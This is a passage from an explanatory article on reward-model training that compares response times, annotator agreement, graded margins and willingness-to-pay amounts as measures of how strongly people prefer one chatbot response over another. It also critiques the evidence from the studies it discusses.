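3. Adjust the scores to make this order as probable as possible. The probability that a comparison comes first is e^*g*, where *g* is its score gap, divided by the sum of the same quantity for everything in the list. The probability of second place follows the same formula with the first comparison removed, and so on.

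Since the imaginary comparison comes last, training also pushes each preferred response's score above the rejected one's. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose a group has two comparisons, with a score gap of 2 for the faster one and 1 for the slower one. The observed order has a probability of 49 per cent. If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be 22 per cent, so training favours the first assignment, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would be the same for both.

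In simulations with up to 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as a choice-only model to match its accuracy and estimated strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a regression that used the simulation's own function for converting utility differences into response times. For this regression, the correlation between the true and estimated sizes of the utility differences was 0.69 when all groups answered equally fast, but 0.24 when their speeds differed. For ResponseRank, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.68. Relying on the order of response times therefore lowers the correlation only slightly when speeds are equal and protects against differences in speed, as long as the groups are chosen well.

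The method did poorly with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, the chatbot comparisons by 227 annotators in which response time mostly reflected text length. They grouped comparisons by annotator and length, but still concluded that response time was not a useful signal of strength in these data. They suspect that the long annotation form was the cause. None of these three papers shows a gain from training a reward model on people's actual response times.

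### Agreement between annotators

Four people judged each comparison in MultiPref, so Kaufmann and colleagues also ranked comparisons by how many annotators agreed. They used the same loss as before, with agreement in place of speed. They didn't need to group comparisons by annotator, because agreement doesn't depend on one person's speed. The reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models identify the best response. It reached the Bradley–Terry model's score with about 30 per cent fewer response pairs, although each pair needed four annotators.

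Agreement among annotators is a choice frequency across people rather than within one person, so it can't distinguish a trivial flaw from a serious one if everyone rejects both. Four answers also give only a rough measure. Four annotators will be unanimous 66 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of people prefer one response, and 25 per cent of the time if 70 per cent prefer it.

Agreement may also have improved the RewardBench 2 score by indicating which labels are reliable. When annotators disagree, the label is more likely to be a mistake, so a model that relies less on such labels should order responses better. This could happen even if agreement didn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

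### Graded ratings as margins

Annotators can also state the strength of each preference, for example by marking one response as slightly or clearly better. A margin loss subtracts a number *m*, set by this grade, from the score gap *g* in the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes ln(1 + e^(−(*g* − *m*))). If *m* is larger for "clearly better" than for "slightly better", the model has to learn a larger gap for the "clearly better" pairs to achieve the same loss.

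The developers have to choose the margins, and their choice affects the estimated strengths. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 73 per cent of the time and always call the one they pick clearly better. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is 1 without a margin, 1.6 with a margin of 1 and 3.5 with a margin of 3. The grades don't determine which margin is right, because "clearly" and "slightly" only rank the strengths of preference. Numbering the grades doesn't solve this, since, as Whitfill and Slocum note, a rating of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean one fifth as good as 5 out of 5.

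People also use the same words differently. If Ana calls a preference clear when the utility difference is above 0.5, and Ben only when it is above 2, a difference of 1 gets the larger margin from Ana and the smaller one from Ben. Ranking each annotator's grades separately, as ResponseRank does with response times, would remove differences in how people use the scale, but also any real differences in how strongly they feel.

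MultiPref's annotators marked their preferences as slight or clear, and Kaufmann and colleagues used these grades to rank each annotator's comparisons. The score on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that stated strengths are noisy and that many annotators used one grade much more than the other, which leaves few comparisons to rank against each other. A margin loss, which this experiment didn't test directly, would have to use the same noisy grades.

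Some methods take the margin from another reward model instead of asking for grades. Whitfill and Slocum object that that model learned its score gaps from better-or-worse labels, so the margin adds no new information about strength.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Their case for collecting such data rests on the theorem that better-or-worse labels can't always identify the model a developer would most prefer. The proof is short:

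1. Take two language models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second model is better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second.
3. Both developers give the same labels, so any training method picks the same model for both. It must be wrong for one of them.

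The theorem applies to labels without errors. Noisy labels could reveal more if a developer judged each pair many times, but preference datasets rarely contain repeated judgments.

If *w* is the amount an annotator would pay to get one response instead of the other, the loss is the squared difference between *w* and the gap in the two responses' scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this method finds the most preferred model if utility is linear in money. If everyone rejects both a spelling error and dangerous medical advice, the choice frequencies are the same for both, but the amounts can still differ.

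Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements on chatbot responses. They reported that stating an amount took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. One high amount was for a full answer to a question about data structures rather than the error message "#NAME?", and one low amount was for the better of two similar explanations of the term "nuclear family". When predicting held-out amounts, a model trained on the amounts had a 56 per cent lower mean squared error than one trained on the same comparisons as better-or-worse labels.

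Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This seems mistaken. The model assumes that the noise in repeated judgements of one pair is logistic, but the difference between the two options can have any distribution across pairs.

One weakness of the amounts as measurements of strength is that labellers never had to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier studies as evidence that real and hypothetical payments aren't very different. If labellers exaggerated every amount by the same proportion, the ratios would still be right, but they might exaggerate more when an improvement sounds important. Another weakness is that labellers, who earned about $15 an hour on average, received bonuses for accuracy, which the researchers judged by how well answers agreed. This could encourage labellers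 to state typical amounts instead of their own.

Linear utility is plausible for a few dollars but not for large amounts. Suppose someone has $1,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Losing $500 is then about 138 times as bad for her as losing $5, although it is only 100 times as much money. Her payments would therefore understate how much more she values a very important improvement than a trivial one.

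The amounts don't provide a shared unit either. Some labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation. After this division, a labeller who cared twice as much about everything would have the same values. The division fits their aim of learning one developer's preferences, but it would be wrong for adding up different people's preferences. Each training comparison also had only one labeller, and on a small separate set the labellers agreed only about 67 per cent of the time.

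### Do the gains show that strength was measured?

The 56 per cent reduction shows that the amounts aren't just noise, since a model can't learn to predict pure noise. But the test labels were of the same kind as the training labels and came from the same five people. If labellers tended to state higher amounts for longer answers, a model could learn this habit and predict the held-out amounts well, even if the labellers didn't care more about those answers.

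Benchmark scores are also weak evidence that a reward model has learned the strength of preferences, because benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 test only whether the better response gets a higher score. Kaufmann and colleagues found that ranking comparisons in random order improved accuracy on MultiPref's held-out comparisons, relative to a Bradley–Terry model trained for three passes through the data. The random order contained no information about strength, so the gain probably came from the ranking loss preventing the model from fitting its training labels too closely. On RewardBench 2, only informative signals helped.

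Whitfill and Slocum also trained chatbots on the amounts, and these gave the preferred response about as often as chatbots trained on better-or-worse labels (51.6 per cent against 51.1 per cent). The gap was larger, at 49.0 per cent against 46.0 per cent, when another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, weighted the prompts by how much the difference in quality mattered. This is a more independent test than predicting the amounts, but it shows that the labellers' priorities resembled Claude's. The paper also gives no margin of error for the difference.

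The best evidence comes from an experiment in which labellers chose between two language models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they chose in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for training on better-or-worse labels. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 per cent, with ties counted as correct for both. The labellers had to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other, much as Suppes's housewife had to decide which appliance to trade. However, the same labellers supplied both the amounts and the choices, and the researchers expanded this version of the experiment after a promising pilot, which may have inflated the result.

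A stricter version could test the ratios between improvements. Whitfill and Slocum say that a score difference of 5 is worth exactly five improvements of 1. Researchers could ask a person to choose between one improvement of 5 and four improvements of 1, and later between the same large improvement and six small ones. If the scores are right and improvements on different prompts add up, she should take the large improvement in the first choice and the six small ones in the second. Researchers could run the same test on score gaps learned from response times, agreement or ratings. They could also make the choices real by using questions the person needs answered and giving her only the improvements she picks.
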